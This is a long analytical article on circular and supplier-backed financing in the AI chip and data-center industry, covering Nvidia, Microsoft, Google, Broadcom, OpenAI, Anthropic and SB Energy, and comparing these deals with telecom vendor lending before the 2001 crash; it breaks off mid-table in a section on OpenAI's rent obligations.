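Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Broadcom have all backed their own customers with cash or credit. The best-known case is Nvidia's plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, later reduced to $30 billion. In 2026, suppliers increasingly used guarantees, which let outside lenders provide most of the money.

### Nvidia's $100 billion letter of intent

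In September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI signed a nonbinding letter of intent. OpenAI would install at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia's systems, and Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in stages as OpenAI installed them. Two months later, Nvidia presented the partnership as a highlight of its quarterly results, according to a summary by Quiver Quantitative.

The plan became the standard example of circular financing because the loop was so short. One supplier would pay one customer, and would pay more as the customer bought more. Nvidia's later estimates for the Ohio campus imply chip sales of $35 billion to $47 billion per gigawatt, which gives a rough idea of how the plan would have worked:

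| For each gigawatt | Amount |
|---|---|
| Nvidia buys OpenAI shares | $10 billion |
| OpenAI buys Nvidia systems | $35 billion to $47 billion |
| Nvidia's profit after manufacturing costs, at its usual 75% margin | $26 billion to $35 billion |
| OpenAI has to find elsewhere | $25 billion to $37 billion |

Nvidia would have earned back its investment from selling the chips even if OpenAI's shares had become worthless. Nvidia's cash would have covered 21% to 28% of their price, much like a discount that OpenAI paid for in shares. But OpenAI would have needed the rest from other investors, lenders or customers, so Nvidia's money alone could not have created all of this demand.

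Nvidia actually committed $30 billion to OpenAI, in the company's $122 billion funding round in early 2026. It had probably not paid all of that by the summer. In the six months to July 26, Nvidia added a net $31 billion to all its stakes in private companies, and it was also buying Anthropic shares during that time. It had promised another $25 billion of investments, some of which may be for OpenAI, with $18 billion due by January 2027.

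OpenAI's plan to buy chips has grown even though Nvidia's planned investment shrank. By August 2026 the plan had reached 12 to 16 gigawatts, which Nvidia valued at roughly $600 billion through 2030. Nvidia's $30 billion investment would cover 5% of that. But that month Nvidia also took on far more credit risk for OpenAI by guaranteeing up to $105 billion at the Ohio campus.

### Nvidia's promise to rent CoreWeave's chips

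Nvidia bought shares in CoreWeave before the cloud company listed in 2025, and it bought another $2 billion of shares in January 2026. Nvidia must also pay for capacity that CoreWeave can't sell to others, under an agreement that runs until April 2032. CoreWeave disclosed the agreement, initially worth $6.3 billion, in September 2025.

CoreWeave pays Nvidia for chips, and Nvidia pays CoreWeave for shares and, if necessary, for the use of those same chips. Nvidia has completed the share purchases and is bound by its promise to rent capacity, but the rent it pays depends on how much capacity CoreWeave's other customers take. The high yield on CoreWeave's bonds in October 2026 showed that lenders still had doubts about the company despite this promise.

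Between May and July 2026, Nvidia extended the idea to other cloud companies. A cloud company buys Nvidia's systems, and Nvidia agrees to rent capacity on them. If another customer offers a better price, the cloud company can take the capacity back and rent it to that customer. Nvidia reported $36 billion of these rental commitments, which typically last six years.

Suppose Nvidia has agreed to rent up to $100 of capacity a year, covering whatever outside customers don't take. If they take 70%, Nvidia owes $30, and if they take none, it owes the full $100. If they take all of it, Nvidia owes nothing and may receive part of the revenue. Nvidia therefore pays most when demand is weakest, after it has already reported the chip sales.

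Nvidia can easily afford these commitments at its present size. The most it expects to owe in one year is $8 billion, in the year to January 2029. That is less than 2% of its annualized revenue, based on the $115.8 billion it reported for the quarter to October 2026.

### Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, made a three-sided agreement with Microsoft and Nvidia on November 18, 2025. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* gives the amounts:

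| Payer | Recipient | Payment | How firm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Anthropic | up to $5 billion for shares | an upper limit |
| Nvidia | Anthropic | up to $10 billion for shares | an upper limit |
| Anthropic | Microsoft | $30 billion for Azure, Microsoft's cloud | a commitment |
| Microsoft | Nvidia | chips for that cloud capacity | amount not disclosed |

Nvidia's loop is longer here than in its plan with OpenAI because its money can return only through Microsoft's chip purchases. Microsoft's loop is direct, but Microsoft would invest at most $1 for every $6 Anthropic spends on Azure. Even if Anthropic put both companies' investments entirely toward its Azure bill, it would need another $15 billion.

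Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $380 billion. Microsoft and Nvidia supplied part of the money, but most came from other investors, so Anthropic's valuation had more independent support than OpenAI's in its last round.

Anthropic's growth has also made the agreement look less circular and less risky. When it signed, its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion, so it had promised Microsoft more than three years of revenue at that rate. By May 2026 its annualized revenue was more than $47 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Anthropic could then plausibly pay for Azure from customer revenue, though some of those customers may be AI companies that also depend on investors' money.

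### The chips Google designed and Broadcom guaranteed

Google invests in Anthropic and also supplies it with TPUs, AI chips that Google develops with Broadcom. In April 2026, Google committed $10 billion in cash at a $350 billion valuation and may invest another $30 billion, according to Axios' *Google's $40B Anthropic move is Big Tech's latest huge AI bet* (2026).

Anthropic is leasing more than a gigawatt of TPU systems, for which lenders have promised $34.5 billion. Broadcom guarantees the chip leases, though the financing is often associated with Google. Google backs the rent on the data centers that will house the chips.

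Epoch AI describes how the chip leases work:

1. Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo, along with Blackstone and several banks, lend money to a special purpose vehicle called AI XPV Platform.
2. The vehicle buys the racks of chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years.
3. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and repay the loans.
4. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks, and must then make up most of what the protected lenders are still owed.

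The lenders accepted three levels of risk:

| Notes | Amount | Interest | Repaid | Broadcom's guarantee? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US government bonds | before B | yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | before B | yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | last | no |

Broadcom's *Form 10-Q* (2026) confirms that the company signed the guarantee on June 8 and capped it at $29 billion. The filing doesn't name Anthropic, but the date, the five-year leases and the amount all match the Anthropic deal. Broadcom's exposure will rise as the racks arrive and fall as Anthropic pays.

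The next table shows how the parties would split the losses in a default, assuming for simplicity that Anthropic had received all the racks and repaid none of the debt.

| The racks sell for | Broadcom pays | A1 and A2 lenders lose | B lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| $32 billion | nothing | nothing | $2.5 billion |
| $10 billion | $20 billion | nothing | $4.5 billion |
| nothing | $29 billion | $1 billion | $4.5 billion |

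Real losses would probably be smaller, because the lenders release the money in about 16 stages and expect to have paid out only $24 billion by summer 2027. Anthropic will have made some of its payments by then.

The guarantee saves Anthropic money. The A2 lenders accept an interest rate 2.75 percentage points lower than the B lenders do, which saves $660 million a year on $24 billion. Epoch AI treats this gap as the most that the guarantee could be worth, because the A2 lenders also get paid first. The $4.5 billion of B notes is the best evidence in the deal that outsiders have confidence in Anthropic, since those lenders have no supplier to rely on. But the B notes make up only 13% of the financing, and they carry a higher interest rate to compensate for the risk.

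Repaying all three loans over five years would cost Anthropic roughly $8 billion a year. That was nearly all of its annualized revenue at the end of 2025, but about a sixth by May 2026.

Google's guarantee works similarly for the buildings. Fluidstack, a cloud company, rents five data centers and supplies the space to Anthropic. The owners of those sites have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of capacity for computers. If Fluidstack stops paying rent, Google covers part of the loss. At Lake Mariner in New York, for example, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a payment towards the debt. In return, TeraWulf, the site's developer, gave Google rights to acquire its shares. Lenders still charge 7.75% on the site's $3.2 billion of debt, perhaps because of construction risk and the limits on Google's support.

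The chip deal also transfers risk from Google to Broadcom. Under an April agreement, Google will sell another 3.5 gigawatts of TPU hardware to Broadcom for Anthropic's use, according to The Decoder. Broadcom has $128 billion of purchase commitments through 2028, nearly all for Google's TPUs. Google is then selling to a large, established company, while Broadcom has to rely on Anthropic to pay or find lenders willing to take that risk.

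Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want to repeat the structure. Broadcom (2026) announced that the platform should support more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity through 2028, for developers including Anthropic and OpenAI. If each gigawatt cost as much as in the first deal, the lenders would need almost $700 billion. Broadcom could hardly guarantee the same share of that. The $29 billion limit on its existing guarantee is already more than its $22.2 billion revenue for the quarter to May 2026 and the $19.6 billion of cash it held. Later deals will have to offer lenders less protection, unless earlier guarantees expire quickly or other companies provide new ones.

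### Nvidia's $500 billion financing platforms

On August 10, 2026, Nvidia announced a similar plan with six financial firms: Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR. They intend to set up separate financing platforms to raise a combined total of more than $500 billion over time. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, said he had approached only six firms and none had refused, according to Gillespie (2026).

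The $500 billion is a target. Nvidia has signed preliminary memorandums of understanding and warns that they may not lead to final agreements. The money can also pay for infrastructure other than chips, so the figure is not a forecast of chip sales.

Roytburg (2026), in *Nvidia found a new way to keep the AI boom funded*, explains how a financing vehicle would raise the money. It buys the chips, leases them to an AI company and borrows against the lease payments. Firms such as Apollo and KKR arrange the debt and place it with the insurers and pension funds whose money they manage. These institutions have to pay annuities and pensions for decades, so they look for investments with steady long-term income.

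In some cases Nvidia may also guarantee part of the chips' future resale value, up to 25% of a project. Nvidia calls this "substantially lower than other compute-financing arrangements", and it is lower than in Broadcom's deal, where the guarantee covers 87% of the debt. Guaranteeing 25% of $500 billion would total $125 billion, more than the limit in Ohio, but Nvidia is unlikely to owe that much because it will decide project by project whether to offer support.

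In this example, a vehicle buys $100 of chips and the customer stops paying when $60 of debt is left. The table compares a loan from the supplier with a loan from outsiders. It assumes that the supplier's 25% guarantee covers losses before the lenders bear any, though Nvidia has not specified this.

| The chips resell for | Supplier made the loan | Outsiders made the loan, supplier guarantees up to $25 | Outsiders made the loan, no guarantee |
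|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | no loss | no loss | no loss |
| $40 | supplier loses $20 | supplier loses $20 | lenders lose $20 |
| $10 | supplier loses $50 | supplier loses $25, lenders lose $25 | lenders lose $50 |

On these terms Nvidia would still bear the whole of a moderate loss, and outsiders would share only a severe one.

The size of the loss depends on how well used chips hold their value. Nvidia says customers still rent its A100 chip six years after launch, and that the hourly price of a one-year H100 rental rose from about $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Both facts support lending against chips, but they come from a period of shortage. Lenders would need to sell the chips after a customer had failed, when rental prices might well be falling.

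### The SEC staff's letter on data center debt

Data center owners can also raise money through securitization, which means selling bonds repaid from the income of particular assets. After the 2008 financial crisis, the United States required most sellers of these asset-backed securities to keep part of the risk, generally 5%. The rule gives them a reason to avoid selling bonds they expect to fail.

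On July 23, 2026, the law firm Latham & Watkins asked the SEC's staff whether the Dodd-Frank risk-retention rule applied to data center securitizations. The staff agreed six days later that it did not, according to The Next Web's *The SEC staff agreed data centre securitisation sits outside Dodd-Frank risk retention*. The reasoning is based on the legal definition of an asset-backed security, which covers only "self-liquidating" financial assets, such as a mortgage, which the borrower's payments gradually turn into cash. A data center doesn't fit that definition because someone has to run it, and it still exists after the bonds have been repaid.

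The seller of $1 billion of these bonds therefore no longer has to keep $50 million of the risk. It can also omit some disclosures that similar deals require, according to Advisor Perspectives' *SEC Exempts Data-Center Bonds From Key Securitization Rules* (2026). The practical change may be modest because sellers, unsure whether they had to follow these rules, had been following some of them voluntarily. Latham & Watkins expects the letter to make such deals cheaper.

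The letter is the staff's opinion and has no legal force, so a court or a later commission could disagree. According to Dechert, another law firm, it also deals only with companies that own the data center itself and repay investors from its operating income. The letter is harder to apply to chips. A lawyer quoted by Katten (2026) thought securitizing Nvidia's compute would be "very similar" to what Latham described, but a five-year lease on chips that lose most of their value looks more like a self-liquidating asset than a building does.

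Hong links the letter to Nvidia's platforms because the letter makes it easier to raise outside money. The staff answered before Nvidia's announcement, but there is no evidence that Nvidia was involved in the request. The letter is somewhat at odds with a warning the SEC gave in May, when Sheri York, a deputy chief accountant there, stressed "the importance of clear disclosure" about data center financing, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Calls for Clear Disclosure About AI Data Center Financing* (2026). Investors now have to rely more on what sellers choose to tell them.

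### Does outside money end the circularity?

In response to the charge of circular financing, Nvidia says its partners will judge each customer and project independently. Joseph Moore of Morgan Stanley agreed that the platforms eased the concern, because outsiders would provide most of the capital and Nvidia's role would be limited. Vivek Arya of Bank of America largely agreed, adding that lenders can move Nvidia's chips from one operator to another.

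An insurer's money doesn't come from Nvidia's own accounts, and an independent lender can refuse a weak project that Nvidia, as the seller, might finance. However, the firms arranging the debt can earn fees on it while insurers and pension funds bear the losses, so the arrangers' willingness to take part is weaker evidence that a project is sound than it would be if they were lending only their own money. Nvidia also expanded its limited role within a week of announcing the platforms by signing the Ohio guarantee.

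Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, called Nvidia's support "in a certain sense, a price cut". Nvidia gives up some of its profit so that customers can borrow more cheaply. He worries more about the source of the money, because insurers and pension funds look for safety and, unlike venture capital funds, generally do not expect many of their investments to fail.

Semafor's *Nvidia partners with lenders to finance AI infrastructure* (2026) interpreted the plan as a sign that there is a limit to how much of the boom even Nvidia will finance alone. The platforms could also outlast Huang's leadership. Nvidia announced his resignation on November 12, 2026, and its finance chief, Colette Kress, became interim chief executive. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that she said the company's commitment to customers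 and partners would not change. Kerravala thinks Nvidia has yet to show who will set its long-term direction, which presumably includes how much more of its customers' debt it will guarantee.

### How much revenue depends on suppliers' money?

NewStreet Research estimated in September 2025 that every $10 billion Nvidia invested in OpenAI would bring Nvidia $35 billion in chip purchases or lease payments. That $35 billion was about 27% of Nvidia's revenue in its previous fiscal year, but is about 8% of its latest annualized revenue. The estimate includes chips that OpenAI would have bought anyway, so it doesn't measure how much Nvidia would lose if it stopped investing.

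Based on Nvidia's accounts, its net investment in private companies equaled 17% of its $177.8 billion of revenue in the six months to July 2026. If those companies had spent all of that money on Nvidia's products during the same months, it would have funded 17% of Nvidia's sales. The true share was surely lower, because some of the companies buy few chips and all have other costs.

Guarantees and promises to rent capacity are harder to measure, since they can support large sales without Nvidia paying anything at first.

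| Nvidia's support | Amount | When it costs Nvidia money |
|---|---|---|
| Promises to rent capacity from AI clouds | $36 billion | if the clouds can't find other customers |
| Data center leases that Nvidia plans to pass on | $20 billion | if nobody takes them over |
| Lease guarantees for smaller clouds | $3.5 billion | if the clouds default |
| Ohio guarantee | up to $105 billion | if OpenAI defaults |
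| Total | up to $164.5 billion | |

The total equals about two and a half quarters of Nvidia's profit at its latest rate. The obligations run for up to 20 years, and the smaller clouds have set aside $712 million to cover some of their possible defaults, so Nvidia could absorb a large part of the total. But weak demand for AI computing could trigger all four at once.

Nvidia replies that most of its customers arrange their own sites and will continue to do so, and its sales figures broadly support that. The largest cloud and internet companies, which can usually pay without a supplier's help, accounted for 51% of its revenue between May and July 2026. A category that includes smaller AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses made up 42%. Neither figure separates financed from unfinanced sales, because a large cloud company may buy chips to rent to OpenAI or Anthropic.

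Nvidia's investments affect its profit more visibly than its revenue. In the first half of its fiscal year, Nvidia reported $23.7 billion of gains on shares it owned, about 17% of its profit before tax. Not all of those shares are in customers, but when a customer's valuation rises, Nvidia can report a gain on its shares in that customer as well as a profit on the chips it sells.

### Where does the SB Energy deal fit?

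| Deal | Support from a supplier | Who bears the loss if the AI company can't pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and OpenAI | $30 billion for shares | Nvidia, as a shareholder |
| Nvidia and CoreWeave | shares, and a promise to rent unsold capacity | Nvidia for the capacity it must rent, CoreWeave and its lenders for the rest |
| Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic | up to $15 billion for shares | Microsoft for unpaid cloud bills, and both as shareholders |
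| Anthropic's TPU leases | Broadcom's guarantee of up to $29 billion | B lenders first, then mainly Broadcom |
| Anthropic's data centers | Google's guarantee of part of the rent | Google, then the sites' owners and lenders |
| Nvidia's platforms | up to 25% of a project, in some cases | Nvidia where it gives support, and outside lenders |
| SB Energy in Milam County | warrants for OpenAI | SB Energy's shareholders and lenders |
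| SB Energy in Ohio, nine buildings | Nvidia's guarantee of up to $105 billion | mainly Nvidia, once the leases start |
| SB Energy in Ohio, eight buildings | none yet | not settled |

In the January deal for Milam County, OpenAI, the customer, put $500 million into its supplier, SB Energy. In the other deals in the table, the suppliers Nvidia, Microsoft and Google put money into their customers. The warrants reward OpenAI for signing but don't protect SB Energy's lenders if OpenAI stops paying. No chip supplier has announced a guarantee of the rent in Milam County, so SB Energy's owners, including OpenAI, carry more of the risk there than in the part of the Ohio site where the rent is guaranteed.

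The guaranteed buildings in Ohio most resemble Anthropic's data centers, because in both cases a chip supplier backs the rent on buildings that will hold its chips. But Nvidia's obligation is much longer, since each Ohio lease lasts 20 years, compared with an initial ten at Lake Mariner and five for Anthropic's chips. A lender can reasonably estimate an AI company's revenue over five years, but hardly over 20.

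The other eight buildings will need another guarantee or lenders willing to rely on OpenAI alone. Anthropic's B lenders wanted 8.5% for taking a similar risk over only five years. If SB Energy had to pay that much on most of its debt, it would keep very little of OpenAI's rent as profit.

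## How close is the comparison with telecom financing before the 2001 crash?

The AI deals closely resemble the loans that telecom equipment makers gave to customers that were not yet profitable. They are less like the deals in which carriers bought network capacity from each other and presented the sales as growth. Lending to customers was legal, and the SEC's cases concerned what companies reported to investors, though critics often mention the two practices together.

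### Loans to young carriers

Start-up carriers in the late 1990s needed more equipment than they could pay for, so the manufacturers lent them the money. Tech Monitor described Lucent, which AT&T had spun off in 1996, as the most aggressive of the lenders, which included Nortel and Motorola. By September 2000 Lucent had promised customers $8.1 billion in loans and guarantees, about 24% of its annual revenue. Customers had used only $2.0 billion of it, according to Lucent Technologies' *Form 10-K* (2001).

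Treasury & Risk (2002) reported that Lucent's sales staff ignored warnings about customers' credit because loans to those customers kept revenue growing at the double-digit rates Wall Street liked.

Winstar, a wireless broadband carrier, had a $2 billion financing deal with Lucent. In April 2001, Winstar missed about $75 million of interest payments, filed for bankruptcy and sued Lucent for $10 billion, according to *Winstar bankruptcy, lawsuit detail ugly side of vendor financing* (Gregson, 2001). *Circular Financing*, by the investor Tunguz (2025), reports that Lucent had refused to lend Winstar a final $90 million and wrote off $700 million.

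The bankruptcy court found that Lucent had threatened to break its commitments unless Winstar bought equipment it didn't need, according to Law Journal Newsletters (2009). The court said Lucent used Winstar as a "mere instrumentality to inflate Lucent's own revenues", as quoted by Fulcrum (2009). An appeals court ordered Lucent to return $188 million to Winstar's estate.

Lucent and Nortel expected to lose most of what their customers had borrowed:

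| | Loans and guarantees in use | Set aside for losses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucent, September 2001 | $3.0 billion | $2.1 billion | 70% |
| Lucent, September 2002 | $1.1 billion | $950 million | 86% |
| Nortel, December 2002 | $1.12 billion | $824 million | 74% |

The Lucent figures come from Lucent Technologies' *Annual Report 2002* (2002) and the Nortel figures from Nortel Networks' annual report for 2003.

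Bad loans were still a small part of Lucent's losses. In fiscal 2001 and 2002, it took charges of $3.5 billion for loans and unpaid bills, about 13% of the $26 billion it lost on continuing operations. Its revenue fell by 26% in fiscal 2001 and 42% in fiscal 2002, as the slump that ruined its borrowers also reduced its sales to other customers.

### Capacity swaps

Carriers sold each other the right to use part of a fiber-optic network, often for 20 years or more. By early 2001 many of Global Crossing's customers would buy capacity only if Global Crossing bought a similar amount from them.

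Suppose two carriers each pay the other $100 for 20 years of capacity. Leaving aside what it cost to build the networks, each carrier's first year looks like this:

| | Revenue spread over 20 years | Revenue booked at once |
|---|---|---|
| Net cash | 0 | 0 |
| Revenue | 5 | 100 |
| Cost of the capacity bought | 5 | 5 |
| Profit | 0 | 95 |

Global Crossing used the first method in its official accounts, so the swaps added almost nothing to its profit there. But it also published a measure called "Cash Revenue", which counted the full price immediately, and analysts relied on that measure and a related one for profit. The SEC's *In the Matter of Global Crossing Ltd* (2005) gives the amounts for the first half of 2001:

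| 2001 | Capacity sales | From swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $567 million | $375 million | 66% |
| April to June | $567 million | $516 million | 91% |

In return for that $891 million in sales, Global Crossing paid or agreed to pay the same carriers about $820 million. It also committed another $242 million for later quarters, bringing the total above what it received. Without the swaps, it would have had an adjusted operating loss of $43 million in the second quarter instead of a profit of $472 million.

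Global Crossing told investors that it had bought from some of its customers, and for how much. But the SEC found that it had not explained that the sales depended on the purchases, or that it probably couldn't keep producing such results. In eight of the 23 swaps, the capacity Global Crossing bought was not ready by the end of the quarter, and in four it hadn't chosen which capacity it was buying. The SEC found reporting violations but did not fine the company. Light Reading (2005) quoted the company as welcoming a settlement "without a finding of fraud". Three executives each agreed to pay $100,000 in a parallel case.

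The charges against Qwest were more serious. The SEC (2004) alleged that Qwest fraudulently recognized over $3.8 billion of revenue between 1999 and 2002, including revenue from equipment and ordinary capacity sales as well as swaps. It said Qwest booked revenue from capacity sales upfront, and used backdated contracts and secret side agreements to hide that it wasn't entitled to do so. Qwest paid a $250 million penalty without admitting or denying the allegations.

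### Where lawful financing ends

A company may lend to its customers and buy from them. The Los Angeles Business Journal noted that even capacity swaps can be legitimate if the companies follow accounting rules. The accounting becomes misleading when a company reports revenue it hasn't earned or conceals terms that investors need to judge its revenue.

Lucent did both, according to the SEC. In a 2004 complaint, the SEC alleged that Lucent improperly recognized $1.148 billion of revenue in its 2000 fiscal year, mainly because staff had promised customers extra credits and incentives outside the written contracts. One such sale was $125 million of software that Winstar bought at the very end of the fiscal year. The SEC did not allege that the loans themselves were fraudulent. Nortel's accounting case was also separate from its lending. The SEC alleged that Nortel booked more than $1 billion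 of sales early, for equipment still in storage.

These cases, together with the general accounting rule on payments to customers, suggest four tests:

| Test | Acceptable | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | the buyer needs the goods | Qwest agreed to buy equipment it never meant to install |
| Fair price | an unrelated buyer would pay about the same | two firms exchange similar sums, so both prices could double together at no net cost to either |
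| Disclosure | investors learn which deals depend on each other | Global Crossing left out the link between its sales and purchases |
| Netting | the seller deducts what it gives the customer from revenue | Lucent staff hid credits they had promised to customers |

Publishing a total is not always enough to pass the disclosure test. Lucent included its loans and guarantees in its annual report for 2000. In January 2001, the accountant Redfield quoted them in *Lucent Technologies Research Report*, commented that "things look okay here", and rated the shares a strong buy for investors who could tolerate risk. Winstar, one of Lucent's borrowers, failed less than four months later. A telecom financing expert interviewed in eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires* said that Lucent's investors "had no idea of the risk they were facing". The totals showed them how much Lucent had promised, but not how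 weak the borrowers were.

### How the SB Energy deal fares

Public documents contain enough information to judge SB Energy's disclosure and its treatment of the warrants, but only some of what is needed to judge real use, and very little about price.

SB Energy is building a data center in Milam County that OpenAI could use to serve paying customers. Permits and satellite images can confirm the construction, but nobody can observe OpenAI's use of the site until it opens. It is harder to check whether SB Energy uses the software it must buy from OpenAI. If most of it went unused, the software purchase, which is far smaller than the lease, would resemble Qwest's unwanted equipment.

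**Fair price.** The companies have not published the Milam County rent or the valuation at which OpenAI bought its SB Energy shares. The sums are very unequal, unlike those in a capacity swap. SB Energy must buy $50 million of software from OpenAI, which invested $500 million in SB Energy and will owe it tens of billions of dollars in rent. The companies are therefore probably not just exchanging invoices, but this doesn't prove that each price is fair, because a generous term in one contract can offset a harsh one in another.

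**Disclosure.** The January announcement left out the warrants, so it would have failed this test if SB Energy had been selling shares to the public. The prospectus does much better. It describes SoftBank and OpenAI as both "strategic investors" and customers, in wording that Renaissance Capital reproduces. It also connects the warrants with OpenAI's role as anchor tenant, the kind of connection that Global Crossing left out.

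**Netting.** SB Energy plans to deduct the cost of the warrants from its rental revenue, which is the right treatment for a discount. The software contract raises a smaller version of the same problem for both companies:

- If SB Energy pays $50 million for software worth $20 million, the other $30 million is in effect a refund to its tenant, and SB Energy should deduct it from rent.
- If OpenAI paid $30 million too much for its SB Energy shares, it in effect gave a customer a refund, and should report only $20 million of the $50 million as software revenue.

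OpenAI doesn't publish full accounts, so outsiders can't check the second case. Neither error would change the deal much, since the rent is so much larger.

On this evidence, the deal does not repeat the accounting abuses at Qwest or Lucent. But SB Energy has not yet reported any rent from OpenAI, so its accounting for the lease is untested.

### Do the AI deals repeat the lending boom?

A company can pass all four tests and still lend to customers who never repay. Most analysts who compare AI with telecom worry about this risk rather than fraud.

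Jay Goldberg of Seaport Global Securities called Nvidia's planned investment in OpenAI "bubble-like" in September 2025 and compared it to parents co-signing a first mortgage, according to Axios' *Nvidia's $100B OpenAI investment fuels AI bubble fears* (2025). Goldberg was already one of Wall Street's most pessimistic Nvidia analysts. In August 2026, Scott Raynovich of the research firm Futuriom wrote of a "grim history" of technology companies turning to finance, citing Lucent and Qwest. Fierce Network's *Nvidia's $500B private equity AI funding deal isn't a good sign* quotes his warning approvingly. Lucent is the better example, because the case against Qwest was about how it reported its sales rather than loans to customers.

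Lucent's experience suggests that a supplier can lose money when it stops financing a customer. When Lucent refused Winstar more money, Winstar went bankrupt and Lucent lost much of what it had already lent. Max Kettner of HSBC saw no problem in 2025, telling Axios that if Nvidia was paying its customers to buy and the spending went too far, "You stop." Nvidia can decline to make new investments, but it can't simply withdraw its guarantee for the Ohio campus, where each lease runs for 20 years.

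UBS's *Should recent AI financing deals be a cause for concern?* also rejected the telecom comparison, partly because the OpenAI deal would supply at most 13% of Nvidia's projected 2026 revenue. That is a good argument about Nvidia, but it doesn't apply to SB Energy, because OpenAI accounts for more than 99% of SB Energy's contracted data center capacity.

Nvidia itself rejected the comparison with Lucent in a leaked memo, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia's $4 trillion rise raises questions about financing its own customers*. Its finances are certainly much stronger, although its promises are now larger in relation to its sales:

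| | Lucent, fiscal year 2000 | Nvidia, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Loans, guarantees and similar promises | $8.1 billion | up to $164.5 billion |
| Compared with annual revenue | 24% | about 36%, at its latest quarterly rate |
| Free cash flow | −$2.1 billion | more than $100 billion a year |

Lucent was short of cash before its customers defaulted, so it had little to cover the losses. Nvidia could cover its maximum obligations from less than two years of free cash flow, as long as its sales held up. The table leaves out the shares Nvidia has bought in its customers.

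In October 2025, Tunguz called the similarities "striking" but concluded that AI was different because it had paying customers. Nvidia's four largest customers generated $451 billion of operating cash flow in 2024. OpenAI is more like the young carriers, since it expects to depend until 2030 on investors' money, which can disappear quickly. Funding for local carriers fell from billions of dollars in January 2001 to nothing by April, and Tunguz counts 47 that went bankrupt between 2000 and 2003.

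Demand is the hardest point to settle. Telecom carriers built far more fiber than they needed. Tunguz writes that they used less than 0.002% of its capacity, but that figure seems to include what the fiber could carry with much faster equipment, so it exaggerates the glut. In AI, by contrast, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business were reporting capacity shortages in 2025, and the rental price of Nvidia's H100 chip rose over the following winter. A shortage now makes it more likely that the first buildings will fill up, but it is weaker evidence about the 2030s and 2040s, when most of SB Energy's rent is due. Lucent also reported shortages of optical components in its annual report for 2000, the year before the crash.

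SB Energy has one clear advantage over the carriers that built networks before they had enough traffic, because OpenAI has already signed for the space. But OpenAI based that commitment on its own forecast of demand. If its customers buy much less than it expects, OpenAI may be unable to pay the full rent it owes under the contract.

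## Who would lose if OpenAI could not pay its rent?

SB Energy's shareholders would be among the first to lose. SoftBank, its largest owner, would lose far more on its OpenAI shares than on its stake in SB Energy. Lenders would bear most of the loss on construction if OpenAI became unable to pay before the Ohio buildings opened, and Nvidia would bear most of it if that happened afterwards. OpenAI probably has enough money to keep paying until 2028, but it will need to raise much more before most of the rent falls due.

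### OpenAI's finances in late 2026

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion between July and September 2026, almost 50% more than in the previous quarter, but its costs were more than twice its revenue. Its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). Counting the shares it gives its staff as a cost, it lost about $13.5 billion.

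OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027, as The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) first reported. It also expects revenue to triple, from $35 billion in 2026 to $105 billion in 2027. A July presentation forecast revenue of $350 billion for 2030, according to Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026).

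OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as in September and nearly 20% below the company's own expectations, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026), which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report. To reach $105 billion in 2027, OpenAI would have to average about twice its November level over the year.

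OpenAI's computing plans have grown faster than its revenue. In February it gave investors a target of about $600 billion through 2030, but the July presentation put computing and infrastructure at $856 billion. Stan cautions that the two figures may not cover the same things. The Journal's figure for OpenAI's commitments is $750 billion. If revenue rose in equal steps between 2027 and 2030, it would total about $945 billion over the five years, and the July plan would take about 90% of it. But partners such as SB Energy finance much of the construction, so OpenAI can pay for part of the plan after 2030.

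OpenAI told the Journal that it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September. It is trying to raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after first seeking $30 billion at $1.4 trillion. It had reportedly raised $11 billion by November 6 (Deutscher, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, 2026) and $15 billion by November 12 (24/7 Wall St., *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*, 2026). In early December it gave investors more time.

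The next table shows estimates of how long the money could last, assuming that the whole $130 billion is cash and that OpenAI uses a third of its 2026 total in the last quarter.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Held at the end of September 2026 | $130 billion |
| New funding round, if it closes in full | +$20 billion |
| Cash used, October to December 2026 | −$15 billion |
| Cash used in 2027 | −$40 billion |
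| Left at the end of 2027 | $95 billion |

In July OpenAI expected to use $278 billion between 2026 and 2030. After the $85 billion for the first two years, that leaves $193 billion for the last three, or about $64 billion a year. At that rate, the remaining $95 billion would run out in mid-2029, months after the first Ohio buildings are due to open. SoftBank's October payment would add about two months if the $130 billion doesn't already include it.

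OpenAI will therefore need new investors or lenders before most of SB Energy's buildings are finished. Borrowing is expensive for OpenAI because it has no credit rating from the major agencies, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026). It is considering a stock market listing in 2027, but two investors told the Financial Times that it might have to accept a valuation below $1.25 trillion unless sentiment improved quickly.

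### The rent compared with OpenAI's revenue

OpenAI is due to pay about $427 billion of the $430 billion data center backlog that Latitude Media reported. That averages $21.4 billion a year over 20 years, assuming the Milam County lease also lasts 20 years. If the rent rises over time, OpenAI will pay less than this at first and more later.

| OpenAI's revenue | Amount | Full rent as a share |
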